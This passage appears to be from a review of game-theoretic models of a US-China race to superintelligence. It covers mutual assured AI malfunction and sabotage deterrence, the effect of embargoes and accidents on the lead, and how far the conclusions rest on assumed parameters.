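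Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat could keep the peace, because neither side will make a bid for dominance if it knows the other can wreck its project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Burying data centres would not easily remove the threat, because construction would take three to five times as long and insiders and hackers could still do damage.

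*Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of the *Triple Risk* authors, agrees that mutual deterrence would slow both sides. But it argues that if laboratories learned to resist hackers and saboteurs, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

A new calculation using the formulas of Roussel and colleagues gives a rough idea of what sabotage is worth to a laggard. It assumes that the gap is 0.3, a safe win is worth 1, the cost of losing control is 1, and sabotage would make the countries equal, after which both would race. Sabotage is then worth 0.38 to the laggard if the frontrunner was racing, but only 0.15 if the frontrunner was pausing. These figures leave out retaliation and war, but they suggest that a leader who visibly slows down gives its rival much less reason to attack.

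Some analysts doubt that a lead could become permanent. Rendall and colleagues cite arguments that countermeasures would protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, and that spying would soon erase any advantage. They also think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. A government could still attack out of mistaken fear during a crisis, especially since nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles.

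### Accidents and deliberate shocks

An earthquake and an embargo can change the gap by the same amount, but an embargo also shows hostility. *Racing to the Precipice* models hostility as enmity, e, so the leader's rule, s = Δ/e, can illustrate the difference. The numbers below are invented, with a deliberate shock raising enmity from 0.6 to 1.

| Event | Gap afterwards | Enmity afterwards | Risk of disaster |
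|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.6 | 50% |
| Accident that hits the laggard | 0.5 | 0.6 | 17% |
| Embargo by the leader | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| Accident that hits the leader | 0.1 | 0.6 | 83% |
| Embargo by the laggard | 0.1 | 1 | 90% |

In this example, the leader's embargo makes the race no safer, because the extra enmity cancels out the safety benefit of the wider gap. An embargo by the laggard is the worst case, since it narrows the gap and makes the countries more hostile. A country hit by an embargo may also expect another one, and may retaliate, as China seems to have done with its mineral controls.

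Governments may not be able to tell accidents from sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which helps to disguise an attack. A government could also mistake a failed training run or a factory fire for sabotage and strike back at a rival that had done nothing.

### Which conclusions rest on assumption alone

Whether greater danger makes countries more careful depends on how the modeller sets up the choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion to Roussel and colleagues, finding that both countries race however large the catastrophe would be. In a simplified version of the model, a catastrophe has probability p and causes each country a loss of D, whichever deploys first. Going first is worth (1 − p)V − pD, where V is the prize, and going second is worth −pD. The difference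 is (1 − p)V, which does not depend on D.

Tan assumes that the rival will race anyway and that coming second is worth almost nothing. Under those assumptions, waiting does not make the world safer. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a country that pauses can still win, and a catastrophe is then less likely. No evidence yet shows which description fits the United States and China better, and the answer could change as a takeoff proceeds.

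The size of every effect also depends on assumed numbers. Roussel and colleagues drew on surveys of researchers for their 15% risk, but the researchers were not asked about a country racing at a particular speed. Gan takes the 75% from the AI Futures Project's worked example and also tests 25%, which shrinks the gap in risk between racing and a common rule from 69 percentage points to 21. Nobody has measured enmity or how much speed a laboratory gains by neglecting safety.

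The prediction that a wide gap will make the leader more careful is a hypothesis, although its logic is clear and more than one model supports it. Somewhat more evidence supports the prediction that a laggard might attack, because governments have considered preventive strikes against nuclear programmes. However, the United States did not attack China's programme, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.
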